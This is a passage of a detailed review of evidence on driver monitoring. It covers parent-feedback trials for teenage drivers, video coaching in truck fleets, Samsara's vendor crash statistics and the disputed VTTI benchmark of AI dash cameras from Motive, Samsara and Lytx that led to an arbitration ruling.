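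Jingzhen Yang, who led the trial, said in an interview that the researchers had found that how parents talk matters as much as what they say (Georgiana, 2026, *Technology and Parent Engagement Reduce Risky Driving in Teens With Traffic Violations*). The published results do not show this. The researchers surveyed families about their conversations and asked parents to submit recordings, but the April paper analyses neither. It also does not measure how often parents opened the reports or used the training materials.

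The earliest studies compared the same teenagers with and without feedback. Sezgin and Lin (2019), in *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents*, describe a 2007 Iowa study by McGehee and colleagues with 26 teenagers and a 2010 study by Carney and colleagues with 18 sixteen-year-olds. In the 2010 study, a camera system gave the teenagers visual feedback, they and their parents received weekly reports and videos, and risky driving fell by 61%. Both studies gave parents and teenagers feedback at the same time, so neither could show whether the parents' feedback or the teenagers' had made the difference.

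Farmer, Kirley and McCartt (2010), in *Effects of in-vehicle monitoring on the driving behavior of teenagers*, randomly assigned 85 teenagers to four groups, varying whether the car sounded alerts and whether parents could see a website listing the violations. Seat belt use improved when parents could see violations, and improved more when the car also sounded alerts. Speeding fell consistently only when the car warned the teenager, the teenager believed that slowing down would keep the violation from being reported, and parents received report cards. The researchers, quoted in Canadian Underwriter, found no consistent effect on sudden braking or acceleration in any group.

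In 2013, Simons-Morton and colleagues tested alerts alone more directly, with 90 teenagers and their parents. For the first month, the device recorded without giving feedback. One group of teenagers then saw a blinking light after each high-force event. The second group saw the same light, and their families also received weekly reports and scores. Event rates fell immediately in the second group. *Learning to Drive Safely*, which reviews the study, concludes that a warning alone does not appear to change how new teenage drivers behave.

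A phone-based system that Creaser and colleagues tested in 2015 produced results much like those of the Ohio trial. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, coaching in the car reduced speeding whether or not parents were notified, but hard braking, turning and acceleration fell only in the group whose parents received notifications.

NHTSA reports that in the 2019 trial by Peek-Asa and colleagues, teenagers who received only electronic feedback had 65% fewer unsafe events than the control group, and those who also received feedback from parents had 85% fewer. Although Yang and colleagues cite this trial among the evidence that alerts alone are insufficient, if NHTSA's summary is right, electronic feedback achieved most of the reduction, and adding feedback from parents more than halved the events that remained.

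Two other studies suggest that parents can help without special training. Farah and colleagues (2014) followed 242 families of young male drivers for a year, including nine months of driving alone. Sezgin and Lin report that drivers whose families received feedback had fewer events than those without feedback, whether or not the parents also received guidance. NHTSA's *Teen Driver Monitoring Technology* (2018) describes a randomised study of 60 newly licensed teenagers in Iowa and Maryland. Lights flashed in the car after an event, and parents received weekly reports. Teenagers with feedback averaged 6.1 unsafe events per 1,000 miles, compared with 35.3 in the control group.

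That is a much larger effect than in Ohio, and the quality of the reports may partly explain the difference. Staff watched a 12-second video of every event and removed events caused by potholes or a sensible response to traffic. Only 59% of the 5,675 recorded events involved unsafe driving. The Ohio system sent no clips to a reviewer, so misleading events stayed in the reports.

Together, these studies make it likely that parents' access to the reports explains much of the Ohio result. The training may also have contributed, perhaps by making arguments less likely, but nobody has shown how much.

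The benefit may also end when the feedback does. In *Driver Coach Study*, Klauer, Ankem and colleagues (2017) gave 92 new drivers in Virginia six months of lights, tones and online video clips, then switched the feedback off for a month. They compared the drivers' rates of crashes and near-crashes with those of 90 teenagers in a separate study who received no feedback. Rates were lower only among teenagers whose parents logged in to the website, and those rates returned to their starting level in the seventh month. Parents chose whether to log in, so the more attentive families may have had safer teenagers anyway. But that cannot easily explain why the improvement disappeared when the feedback stopped.

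The Ohio researchers kept recording for three months after the programme ended, so they could have tested whether any improvement lasted. Their protocol called for separate analyses at three and six months, but the published results combine all six months. A steady improvement would therefore look the same as a large early one that had disappeared by the end.

### How far the result can be trusted

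The Ohio trial could easily have missed a modest effect of feedback alone. The researchers chose the number of families by assuming that feedback would halve the rate of events and that parent training would halve it again. The interval for feedback only is compatible with a 26% reduction. The control group also knew they had devices in their cars, so the trial can't show whether recording alone makes teenagers drive more carefully.

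The trial did not measure crashes either, which would have taken many more families. The protocol *Promoting transportation safety in adolescence* sets out a plan to enrol 1,200 pairs, each a new driver and a parent, to test whether a programme called Drivingly affects crashes over 12 months. ProjectDRIVE's researchers have court records of repeat tickets, which would be a useful independent check, but they have not yet reported results from them.

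An independent check matters because the device that gave the feedback also measured the result. Teenagers with feedback could learn what made the car beep. Some may have started to brake earlier and more gently, which is safer. Others may have learned to keep their braking just under the −0.45g threshold, which would improve their record but hardly change the risk. The device also recorded whoever was driving, so parents or siblings may have made some trips.

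Missing data also weakens the comparison between groups. The researchers excluded 25 of the 265 randomised pairs (9%) because too much driving data was missing, yet they describe the analysis as intention-to-treat, which normally means keeping everyone in their assigned group. Families who lost interest, or teenagers who unplugged the device, may be over-represented among those 25. After the exclusions, every group had 39 boys and 41 girls, which suggests that the researchers recruited replacements to keep the groups matched. Data from replacements would not show how the excluded teenagers drove.

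The remaining groups also differed in ticket type and household income. In the control group, 48% of teenagers had a ticket related to speeding, compared with 36% in the parent-training group. Only 8% of control families had household incomes below $80,000, compared with 28% in the feedback-only group. Such differences can arise by chance with 80 families per group. The protocol had planned to account for factors such as race and past crashes, but the final models adjusted only for sex and age. The feedback was also active from installation, so the researchers had no recording of how each teenager drove without it. These imbalances probably do not explain the whole effect of parent training, but they make its size less certain.

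Most of the families were well off. At least 77% had incomes of $80,000 or more, compared with a state median of $69,680, and 78% of the parents had a four-year degree. Nine in ten teenagers had their own car. A parent who works nights or shares one car with the family may find it harder to attend video calls and work through two or three lessons a week.

ProjectDRIVE used fixed thresholds and no cameras, so it cannot show whether AI video detects phone use accurately or whether teenagers would accept a camera pointed at them. Having someone follow up is probably important with AI monitoring too, since a more accurate alert still leaves the teenager to decide what to do about it. Video may add little to that follow-up. In the 60-teenager NHTSA study, parents who received clips had no more success than parents who received reports without them, though with about 20 teenagers per group the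 study could have missed a moderate difference. AI might be more useful for removing misleading events before parents see them, which NHTSA's reviewers did by hand, but the Ohio trial did not test this use.

### Which families join and stay

The researchers took 45 months to enrol 265 families at six courts, about six a month. The pandemic delayed court cases for part of that time, and the researchers extended recruitment to social media. Most families stayed once enrolled. Besides the 25 excluded pairs, 18 dropped out after providing enough data for the analysis, and these 43 pairs make up 16% of those enrolled. Only one of the 18 left because of concerns about the device.

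Rose and colleagues interviewed 20 parents who had completed the programme. Most had joined to help their teenagers drive more safely, and several saw the payments as a bonus. Busy schedules were the main obstacle. Some teenagers were reluctant at first, and one parent recalled, "my son was going to participate whether he wanted to or not". The study required the teenager's assent, but a 17-year-old who depends on a parent for a car and insurance may not feel free to refuse.

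Kaur, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging traffic citations as teachable moments*, contacted 91 parents and interviewed 38. Parents liked having an outside source of evidence because their teenagers were less likely to dismiss it as nagging. They complained about having to use several websites with different usernames. Some found the speed alerts too rigid, and one family turned the beeping off because they could not adjust it. The parents' views are probably more favourable than average because all of those interviewed had finished the programme and the interviewers worked on the project.

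Neither study interviewed the teenagers. In earlier interviews that Sezgin and Lin describe, teenagers saw monitoring as an objective and credible record of their driving, but also as a tool for punishment and an invasion of privacy.

Families seem less keen on monitoring outside a paid trial. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which ran the study by Farmer and colleagues, warned in a press release carried by Auto123 that teenagers and even parents may be hard to persuade to use the devices. It also found that teenagers may become less careful over time if they think their parents have stopped paying attention. NHTSA lists cost, privacy and parents' trust in their teenagers among the reasons families decline.

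Some of the Ohio parents wanted courts to make the programme compulsory. That would reach families who would never volunteer, but the trial provides no evidence about how those families would respond. Compulsion would also remove the safeguards that kept participation separate from the teenager's case. A follow-on trial, listed in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Teen Driving Translation Study (NIH)*, is enrolling 290 pairs to compare training by experts with training by other parents. If the parent trainers do as well as the experts, courts could offer the programme more cheaply, but comparing trainers will not show whether parents need the training or only the reports.

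## Event-triggered video and coaching in truck fleets

Trucking companies were coaching drivers with event-triggered video, the method the 2007 Iowa study used with teenagers, well before AI cameras arrived. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech tested one such product, DriveCam, for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US truck safety regulator. The agency published the results in *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010).

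Carrier A hauled dry goods over long distances in the Southeast, and Carrier B delivered drinks and paper goods locally in the Northwest. Each fitted recorders to 50 trucks, and 36 drivers at A and 41 at B provided enough data to analyse. When a recorder detected a force of about 0.5g, it saved 12 seconds of video of the road and the driver's face, and the vendor's analysts noted any risky behaviour. For the first four weeks, drivers got no feedback and managers could not see the clips. For the next 13 weeks, a light flashed after each trigger, and managers could watch the clips and coach drivers.

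Risky events fell by 38% at Carrier A, from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles, and by 52% at Carrier B, from 4.0 to 1.9. The study had no control group, so changes in weather, routes or workload could have caused some of the fall. The reported p-values, 0.046 and 0.03, match one-sided tests, which test only for improvement. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.09 and 0.07, and neither result would be statistically significant.

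A breakdown by type of event casts more doubt on Carrier B's result. The rates below are each carrier's events divided by its total miles, so they differ slightly from the published averages across drivers.

| Events per 10,000 miles | A, before | A, with feedback | B, before | B, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Driver not wearing a seat belt | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
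| All other events | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Following too closely | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

At Carrier B, the whole improvement came from a drop in seat-belt events. Other events became more common, and the rate of following too closely more than doubled. Even the seat-belt figures are doubtful, because drivers blocked the driver-facing camera in 276 recordings during the feedback phase, compared with 2 before it, and analysts could not see belts or phones in those recordings. Some drivers probably did buckle up, since managers at B sent everyone messages about the company's seat-belt policy, although they rarely showed anyone a clip.

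Carrier A's managers had worked there much longer than the other carrier's and followed the coaching instructions more closely. Its drivers blocked the camera only 10 times, and events other than seat-belt violations fell by more than a quarter. Hickman and Hanowski credited the videos, because the 13 drivers who watched their own clips with a manager had 42% fewer events, a statistically significant fall. But the other 23 drivers had 34% fewer, and an 8-point gap between such small groups could easily be due to chance. The two carriers recorded only seven collisions in total, far too few to show an effect on crashes.

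### What coaching adds to a warning light

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research agency, ran a larger study with a control group. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) covers 315 vehicles at 20 sites, which 625 people drove between 2012 and 2014. The vehicles came from two companies, one that delivered goods to convenience stores in refrigerated trucks and one that sent technicians to oil and gas sites in pickups.

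After a baseline period, the researchers gave Group 1 warning lights alone, then lights with coaching. Group 2 got lights with coaching first, then lights alone. Group 3, the control group, had cameras but no lights or coaching. All individual feedback stopped in a final period. The lights turned yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. In the coaching periods, supervisors were meant to meet privately each week with every driver who had a serious event to go through the video. They logged at least one session with 88% of the drivers who needed one.

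Drivers with cameras learn to "drive softer", in the vendor's phrase, so a driver can stop triggering the recorder but still use a phone. This affects many fleet statistics, and the vendor normally adjusts its thresholds to keep clips coming in. To avoid the problem, the researchers fixed the thresholds at a sensitive level and randomly sampled one clip per vehicle per day. The vendor's reviewers checked each clip for about 60 behaviours and scored its severity from 0 to 4. The table shows the share of clips that scored 3 or 4, such as those of a driver texting, and the share with an unfastened seat belt.

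| Group and period | Serious risky driving | Unbelted |
|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2, baseline | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Group 1, lights before coaching | 7.5% | 19.4% |
| Group 2, lights after coaching | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| Groups 1 and 2, coaching and lights | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Groups 1 and 2, after feedback ended | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| Control, baseline | 12.6% | 31.2% |
| Control, middle two periods | 9.8% | 40.1% |
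| Control, final period | 10.6% | 25.3% |

Serious risky driving declined in the control group too, perhaps because every site displayed a weekly graph of its drivers' overall safety. Lights alone did not produce a significantly larger decline than the control group's (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.43). Coaching combined with lights reduced serious risky driving significantly more than the control condition (published odds ratio 0.52, 0.33 to 0.82) and more than lights alone.

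The published ratio of 0.52 probably exaggerates the benefit of coaching. In the clip counts, the odds of serious risky driving fell by 46% with coaching and by 24% in the control group, which gives a ratio of about 0.72. Adjustment for other factors cannot explain the difference, because the model included only group and period. But 0.52 is almost exactly 0.72 squared, and the published ratios for coaching versus lights and for the period after feedback ended are also close to the squares of the ratios from the counts. This would happen if the calculation added the effects in Groups 1 and 2 instead of averaging them. In that case, coaching reduced the odds by about 28% relative to the control group, with an interval of roughly 9% to 43%. That reduction is still statistically significant, but much smaller than the 48% implied by the published ratio.

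The comparison suggests that coaching helped because a clip shows a supervisor what the driver was doing, so the supervisor can ask for a specific change. A warning light signals hard braking or swerving, which drivers usually know about already, and it cannot respond to phone use or an unfastened belt. Rolling through stop signs and red lights made up 36% of the behaviours in serious clips, and unfastened belts another 20%.

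However, the outcome measure could understate the lights' effect because the trial sampled only one clip per day. A driver who went from ten harsh stops a day to two would still contribute one clip. The trial therefore cannot show whether the lights reduced the number of harsh manoeuvres, which they were designed to do. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the lights might look more effective if researchers measured only those manoeuvres.

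Coaching also combined a video, a conversation and the driver's knowledge that a supervisor had seen the event. No group had supervisors who watched clips without discussing them, and the researchers did not know whether either company rewarded or disciplined drivers. The Ohio trial with teenagers had a similar limitation because parents received reports and training together. In both trials, feedback worked better when it also reached someone with authority over the driver.

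Serious risky driving stayed low after coaching stopped, so fear of the supervisor probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. For seat-belt use, however, the coached groups' improvement was no longer significantly larger than the control group's by the final period. Drivers may have learned to stop properly at junctions but buckled up mainly because someone was checking. Johan Land, who runs Samsara's safety products, also doubts that surveillance alone has a lasting effect. In Overdrive's *Video is only part of an overall safety system*, he says that events fall at first because drivers feel watched, then rebound "within a week or two".

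The trial has other weaknesses. The researchers randomised the 13 oil and gas sites but not the seven delivery sites. They discarded 16% of clips because the view was obstructed. They also left out collisions, which the vendor would not score because of liability concerns. NIOSH concludes that video coaching can reduce risky driving, but in its summary it still asks whether drivers who brake hard more often are more likely to crash.

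A later Virginia Tech study followed 354 drivers in seven fleets over 3.8 million miles. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, high-severity events fell by 64% in one fleet and 37% in another during monitoring and coaching. Coaching worked better within a week of the event, according to Truck Drivers US's *How Effective Are In-Cab Monitoring and Coaching Systems?*. In Hickman and Hanowski's study, the average delay before coaching was about six days at Carrier A and ten at Carrier B. Truck Drivers US reports that the reductions were 73% and 69% in the two months after the system was removed. This fits the NIOSH finding that some habits last, but these figures compare fleets with their own earlier records, not with fleets that had no system.

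### Samsara's 73%

AI cameras do not have to wait for a hard stop, so they might work better than the recorders in these studies. No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to test this by comparing crashes in fleets with AI cameras to crashes in a credible control group. The closest recent evidence concerns roadside cameras. LSE's *How AI traffic enforcement makes roads safer* describes a study of junctions in a large Chinese city, where AI enforcement cameras reduced nearby accidents compared with conventional cameras or none. Drivers there faced the traffic authorities, not an employer with a coaching programme, so the result may not apply to cameras in truck cabs.

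In June 2026 the trucking industry's research institute, ATRI (2026), was still recruiting companies for a study of driver-facing cameras and safety. ATRI uses its *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) to request a year of data from before the cameras were installed and a year from after, and plans a separate survey of companies without them. These data could provide a useful comparison, although companies that choose cameras and volunteer their records may differ from the rest.

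The most prominent figure comes from a vendor. In October 2025, Samsara (2025) announced that fleets using its full AI safety package of dual-facing cameras, in-cab alerts and coaching had reduced their crash rate by 73% over 30 months. Samsara analysed more than 2,600 fleets, each with at least 175 vehicles, and reported a 37% reduction across all of them. It does not say how many used the full package.

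The comparison uses customers' first full month on the platform as the baseline, rather than the years before they bought the system or similar fleets without it. This could make the benefit look too small, because the baseline would already include any improvement from the first few weeks. A single month is also a poor baseline for crashes, which are rare and vary with the season.

A more serious problem is that Samsara's method, taken literally, mostly compares customers who joined in 2022, late in their time on the platform, with different customers who had just joined. Samsara included customers who first bought its software between 2022 and December 2025, although it published the report two months before that window closed. It tracked crashes from January 2023 to June 2025, which is exactly 30 months. Only a fleet that started in January 2023 could therefore supply both a first month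 and a thirtieth month, and its comparison would be between January and June. Samsara may have followed the same fleets throughout, but it does not say so in its methodology.

The crash rate could fall without anyone driving better if the mix of fleets changed. In Samsara's own data, mining, oil and gas fleets crash at 2.06 times the overall rate, and transportation and warehousing fleets at 0.69 times. If each group drove half the miles in month one and only the second group remained by month 30, the combined crash rate would fall by 50%. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the 73% drop.

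Dropout could have a similar effect. Fleets that disliked the cameras, or saw no benefit, may have cancelled before month 30, so over time the remaining customers would increasingly be those for whom the system worked. Samsara's chart shows an odd jump that would fit this explanation. Between months 24 and 30, the reduction among full-package fleets grew from 60% to 73%, so their remaining crash rate fell by a third in six months. The reduction among all large fleets barely changed. A change in which fleets were counted, or a small number of them, seems at least as likely an explanation as drivers suddenly improving after two years of coaching.

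Fleets also chose the full package themselves. A company that pays for coaching and has managers with time to do it probably takes safety more seriously in other ways. Kelly Soderlund, Samsara's head of insights, told Menzies in *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams* that larger fleets are "better at enforcement" and have more resources. Such a company may introduce stricter hiring, dismiss its riskiest drivers or buy trucks with automatic braking during the same 30 months. Each would reduce crashes, and Samsara, using its method, would attribute the reduction to its package.

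Regression to the mean is probably a smaller problem here, because Samsara's baseline starts after a company buys the cameras. Companies often buy them after a bad run of crashes, and their records would tend to improve anyway, but a run of pure bad luck should be over by the time the baseline starts. A longer-lasting problem, such as an influx of inexperienced drivers, could still make the first month unusually bad.

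The problem is worse for another Samsara result, a 43% improvement in the federal "Unsafe Driving" score, which ranks trucking companies on their recent safety record. That comparison does use the 30 months before adoption, but it covers only "improving customers", so it excludes fleets whose scores got worse.

The report states that its analysis shows association, not causation. But in Samsara's announcement, Land said the findings confirmed that AI was "actively preventing crashes at scale", and a Samsara handout on the New Mexico legislature's website presents the 73% figure without the report's caveat.

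The figure supports a more modest claim, that large fleets using the full package had a much lower crash rate late in their time with Samsara than its newer customers had at the start. This is what one would expect if the package works, and the evidence on coaching makes some benefit plausible. But the comparison gives a fleet manager no good reason to expect a 73% reduction, or even 37%. Samsara could learn much more from its own data by following a fixed group of fleets and comparing those that switched on alerts and coaching early with similar fleets that did so later.

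### The employers' case

Employers can justify cameras with a reduction smaller than 73%. Crashes involving large trucks killed nearly 6,000 people in the United States in 2022, according to UC San Diego TREDS, so a measure that prevented one in twenty of those deaths would save about 300 lives a year. Truck drivers work alone, so without a camera a supervisor may learn about a dangerous habit only after a crash. Transport Topics' *How AI Is Unlocking New Value From Onboard Cameras* describes a company that discovered a driver had accumulated more than 200 alerts for following too closely. After a manager talked to the driver, there was only one more alert. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how easy it can be to fix a problem once somebody knows about it.

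Lawsuits give employers another reason to use video. Juries sometimes award more than $10 million after a truck crash, enough to bankrupt a small company. In *How fleet managers can reduce litigation risks and improve truck safety*, Fontana (2026) also warns fleets about staged crashes. Without video, a case may come down to the truck driver's word against someone else's, and jurors may be inclined to blame the larger vehicle.

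Video can protect drivers as well as companies. Bill Graves, then head of the American Trucking Associations, said that other motorists initiate most serious truck crashes, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. The FMCSA lets companies submit video to show that a crash was not preventable, and notes this in the carrier's safety record. Without video, a driver falsely accused by a motorist may lose their job, so a camera can help the driver even if it never prevents a crash.

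Protection from false claims is a strong argument for road-facing cameras but a weaker one for driver-facing cameras. Michael Lasko, a safety executive at Boyle Transportation, told Transport Topics that professional drivers now expect this protection. Boyle's trucks have cameras facing the road and along each side, because most of its accidents happen beside the truck. A driver-facing camera could help prove that a driver was alert, but it could equally give the other side's lawyers a clip of the driver looking at a phone.

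Whether cameras prevent crashes also depends on what managers do with the footage. Sentry Insurance gives trucking customers a "nominal discount" for sharing data from one vendor's system. Its head of transportation products, Nick Saeger, cautioned that having cameras does not necessarily make a fleet better. He said Sentry was close to finding a reliable link between particular behaviours and accidents, "but we're not quite there yet". An insurer has a financial interest in finding that link, so the small discount suggests that Sentry does not yet expect cameras alone to reduce claims by much.

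### Electronic logs and the pressure to deliver

American truck drivers had already experienced compulsory monitoring on a large scale. Federal rules generally limit them to 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off duty. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to hide extra driving. From December 2017, most had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically.

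*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used federal inspection and crash records to study the effects of the electronic logging mandate. Many large carriers already had electronic logs, so they could serve as a comparison for small carriers, which had to change the most. Once the government enforced the mandate, small carriers' drivers broke the hours rules much less often, which was the immediate aim. But crashes did not measurably fall, and inspectors cited these drivers for more unsafe driving, including speeding.

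Delivery pressure can explain all three findings. Suppose a driver used to cover 600 miles in 12 hours, an average of 50 mph, but wrote down 11 hours. With an electronic log, the driver must finish in 11 hours, which requires averaging about 55 mph. If the customer's deadline and the pay per mile stay the same, the driver has a reason to speed or skip a break. Faster driving may then cancel any safety gained from less fatigue.

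Casey, Miles-Johnson and Stevens (2025) describe the same kind of pressure in *I’m Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, based on interviews with 36 truck drivers and eight managers in Australia. About two-thirds of Australian truck drivers are paid by distance or tonnage, so they earn nothing while they rest. Some record waiting or loading time as rest, so their records comply with the rules even though they are still tired. Casey and colleagues found that electronic monitoring may reduce the risk of fatigue, but that fixed roadside cameras can increase it.

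An AI camera makes this kind of substitution harder because it can monitor speed, following distance and signs of drowsiness together, but the reason for it remains. In Samsara's report, recorded phone use fell by 96% over 30 months but speeding by only 23%. These figures are open to the same doubts as the crash rate, and drivers may have become better at keeping phones out of view. Still, the difference is what we would expect if drivers were under delivery pressure. Putting down a phone adds almost no time to a trip, whereas slowing from 70 mph to 65 adds about 40 minutes to a 600-mile one. A supervisor can coach a driver to slow down, but unless the company also allows the extra 40 minutes, the driver has to make up the time some other way.

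## The disputed benchmark of AI dash cameras

A supervisor can coach a driver about phone use only if the camera detects the phone. In spring 2023 the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) used its test track to compare three AI dash cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx, whose DriveCam recorder Hickman and Hanowski had studied in truck fleets. Motive paid for the test, and its camera won by a wide margin. Motive advertised the results for more than two years, until an arbitrator ruled that its comparative claims were "literally false".

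### Six behaviours, one driver

Camden, Soccolich and colleagues (2023), in *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing*, describe the design. VTTI bought each camera new from its maker, and a professional installer mounted all three side by side in one truck. The same man drove every trial. Motive chose the six behaviours, and VTTI worked out how to stage them:

- Phone call: the driver picked up a phone, looked down at it twice for two seconds, then held it to his ear for 30 seconds.
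- Texting with the phone raised: he held the phone in view of the camera for 12 seconds and looked mostly at the screen.
- Texting in the lap: he did the same with his hand resting on his lap.
- Close following: he drove about one second behind a car for 30 seconds, at up to 50 mph.
- Rolling stop: he drove past a stop sign at 15 mph.
- No seat belt: he drove unbelted for at least 30 seconds, reaching more than 45 mph.

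He performed each behaviour five times in daylight, five times at night under road lights and three times at twilight without them. The team then swapped the cameras round and repeated everything until each camera had been in all three positions on the windscreen. Each camera therefore had 39 planned trials of each behaviour, or 234 in total. A trial was a success if the camera gave the correct in-cab alert before the behaviour ended.

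| Trials with a correct in-cab alert | Motive | Samsara | Lytx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 95% | 38% | 28% |
| Texting, phone raised | 92% | 47% | 18% |
| Texting, phone in lap | 53% | 15% | 8% |
| Close following | 67% | 18% | 28% |
| Rolling stop | 77% | 0% | Alert switched off |
| No seat belt | 100% | 0% (alert not properly enabled) | 100% |

Even Motive's camera missed nearly half of the lap-texting trials, and a driver who wanted to hide a phone would probably hold it there.

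Some alerts reached the driver but not the online dashboard that a supervisor would use. Samsara's camera alerted the driver in 47% of the raised-phone trials, but about two-thirds of those alerts did not appear on the dashboard. Motive's camera recorded every close-following trial on the dashboard but warned the driver in 67% of them. The companies have different rules for what they upload, which matters because warning lights without coaching did little to reduce serious risky driving in the NIOSH trial.

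### How Motive reached 86%

In July 2023 Motive announced that its camera had alerted drivers to unsafe behaviour 86% of the time, compared with 21% for Samsara and 32% for Lytx. These figures match the share of trials that produced an alert in the cab or on the dashboard, averaged equally across the six behaviours. They match only if Samsara is given a zero for the seat-belt alert, which nobody had properly enabled, and Lytx a zero for the rolling-stop alert, which it had switched off for all its customers.

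Without those two behaviours, the averages are 85% for Motive, 32% for Samsara and 23% for Lytx. Motive's average drops from about four times Samsara's to less than three times, and Samsara overtakes Lytx.

Motive's *Fleet dash cam comparison* later gave the figures as 81%, 26% and 34%. The 81% equals Motive's average for in-cab alerts alone, but the same calculation gives 20% for Samsara and 30% for Lytx. Leaving out each rival's disabled alert raises these to 24% and 36%, which still don't match. By December 2025 Motive was making the narrower claim that its camera gave alerts for four behaviours "two to four times more often" than its competitors' cameras, which is close to what the tables show.

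Lytx had switched off its rolling-stop alert because it produced too many false alerts. A benchmark that counts only correct alerts penalises that decision, because leaving the alert on could have raised Lytx's score but not lowered it.

Settings may explain some of the other low scores. The Motive and Samsara cameras were set to give a close-following alert at a gap of 1.0 second. VTTI calculated that a risky truck driver would leave 1.07 seconds, then had its driver aim for about one second. At 50 mph, the difference between 1.0 and 1.07 seconds is only five feet, so a small drift could have left the truck too far back to trigger either camera. Samsara's camera also waited 15 seconds before alerting, while Motive's waited 10. Samsara's few alerts came 26 seconds into the trial on average, so other trials may have ended too soon. But settings cannot explain the result for Lytx's camera,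 which was meant to alert after four seconds at a gap of 1.5 seconds and still missed 72% of the trials.

Samsara's camera detected none of the rolling stops, which is also suspicious because the driver passed the sign at 15 mph, above the camera's 10 mph threshold. The detector failed in every trial, day and night, so it may have been disabled or unsuited to the track, but Camden and colleagues do not explain the result.

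The reported confidence intervals, such as 1.65 to 3.69 for Motive's advantage over Samsara on phone calls, show how much the ratio might vary if the same man repeated the same call in the same truck. Because all 39 trials involved that one man, the intervals can't show how the cameras would perform with other drivers.

### What the revised report disclaims

VTTI issued a second revision of the report in October 2025, two months after the arbitration hearings. In it, Camden and colleagues state that VTTI learned about Samsara's disabled seat-belt alert only after the study. They also state that VTTI did not assess the cameras' ability to detect unsafe driving, any safety benefit, or whether one camera's features were better than another's, and that it did not assess false alerts in any depth.

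The revised report denies testing detection, although the test counted hundreds of alerts. A camera can recognise a phone and stay silent because the driver has not held it for long enough or because someone has turned the alert off. The test therefore measured the combined effect of detection and settings and cannot separate them. However, the methods chapter retains some older wording and still gives the main goal as finding which systems "successfully detected" each behaviour.

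The missing false-alert data are a more serious gap. An experimenter in the passenger seat noted false alerts, but the results do not include totals. False alerts also did not lower a camera's score, so a device that beeped continuously about every behaviour would have scored 100%.

The revised report also has obvious mistakes. The table of alert times has identical rows for phone calls and texting with a raised phone, and a table from VTTI's separate survey of 188 truck drivers has identical ratings for seat-belt and close-following alerts. These mistakes do not affect the success rates, but they are surprising in a report that VTTI had revised twice.

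### The arbitration

Samsara sued Motive in January 2024, alleging patent infringement, misuse of its platform and false advertising. *Motive Countersues Samsara Over Intellectual Property Claims* (Lockridge, 2024) reports Samsara's complaints that Motive's benchmarks ignored false positives, used default settings that differed between cameras, and tested phone detection with Samsara's "Mobile Usage" feature off. If the feature was off during the VTTI test, Samsara's phone results are as unreliable as its seat-belt result.

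VTTI says it checked with each vendor that the relevant alerts were on and working, but that check missed the seat-belt problem. Motive says Samsara declined an invitation to take part in the studies, while Samsara says it did not know about the test until the results came out.

Motive moved the non-patent claims from court to private arbitration, relying on a clause in Samsara's terms of service. According to FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive’s marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* (2026), the arbitrator awarded Samsara $30.3 million in February 2026. The decision is sealed, and the amount became public only because Samsara disclosed it in its annual report. Samsara describes the case as one of breach of contract, fraud and unfair competition as well as false advertising, so the award cannot be attributed to one misleading benchmark alone.

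The arbitrator also issued a permanent injunction. FleetOwner's *Both Motive and Samsara share wins and losses in ongoing legal battle* reports that Motive removed the study from its website. Motive's product page, *AI Dashcam*, now carries a corrective notice about claims that tests by VTTI and another firm, Strategy Analytics, had shown Motive's camera to be "three-to-four times more successful, accurate and speedy" than Samsara's. The notice states that an arbitrator has ruled these claims "literally false" under the Lanham Act, the federal law that lets companies sue competitors over false advertising. A company that proves literal falsity does not need a survey to show that customers were deceived, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation in the Age of AI Marketing* (2026) explains.

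The ruling described in the notice concerns Motive's advertising. It contains no finding that VTTI invented or miscounted alerts, or that Samsara's camera works well. Even if every number in VTTI's report is right, the report's tables show that Motive's advertisement overstated the results. Motive's camera took an average of 6.9 seconds to alert the driver to raised-phone texting and Samsara's took 7.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. For close following, Motive's was about 1.7 times as fast. No result in the tables shows that it was three times as fast as Samsara's. VTTI could not have shown that it was three times as accurate either, since accuracy depends partly on false alerts.

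Because the decision is unpublished, nobody outside the case can tell how far the arbitrator criticised the test itself. Adam Eltoukhy, Samsara's chief legal officer, has called on Motive to allow its publication. Motive's chief executive, Shoaib Makani, told employees that customers choose its cameras after trying them in their own vehicles for months, not because of a study. Such a trial covers a fleet's own drivers and roads, but a manager who looks only at the alerts will not see the phone use that a camera missed.

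In the separate patent dispute, the US International Trade Commission found in February 2026 that Motive had committed no violation, but Samsara made further patent claims in a Texas court that June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsara Adds Claims to Motive Safety Patent Dispute* (2026).

The Strategy Analytics test, which Motive commissioned, gives another reason to distrust a single headline figure. According to Motive's 2022 *Strategy Analytics* press release, Motive's camera detected unsafe behaviour 89% of the time, Lytx's 61% and Samsara's 15%. Lytx scored almost twice as high as it did a year later in the VTTI test, which Motive also commissioned. Its camera is unlikely to have become that much worse in a year, so the difference probably comes mostly from the choice of behaviours, devices and settings.

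### Why false alerts matter

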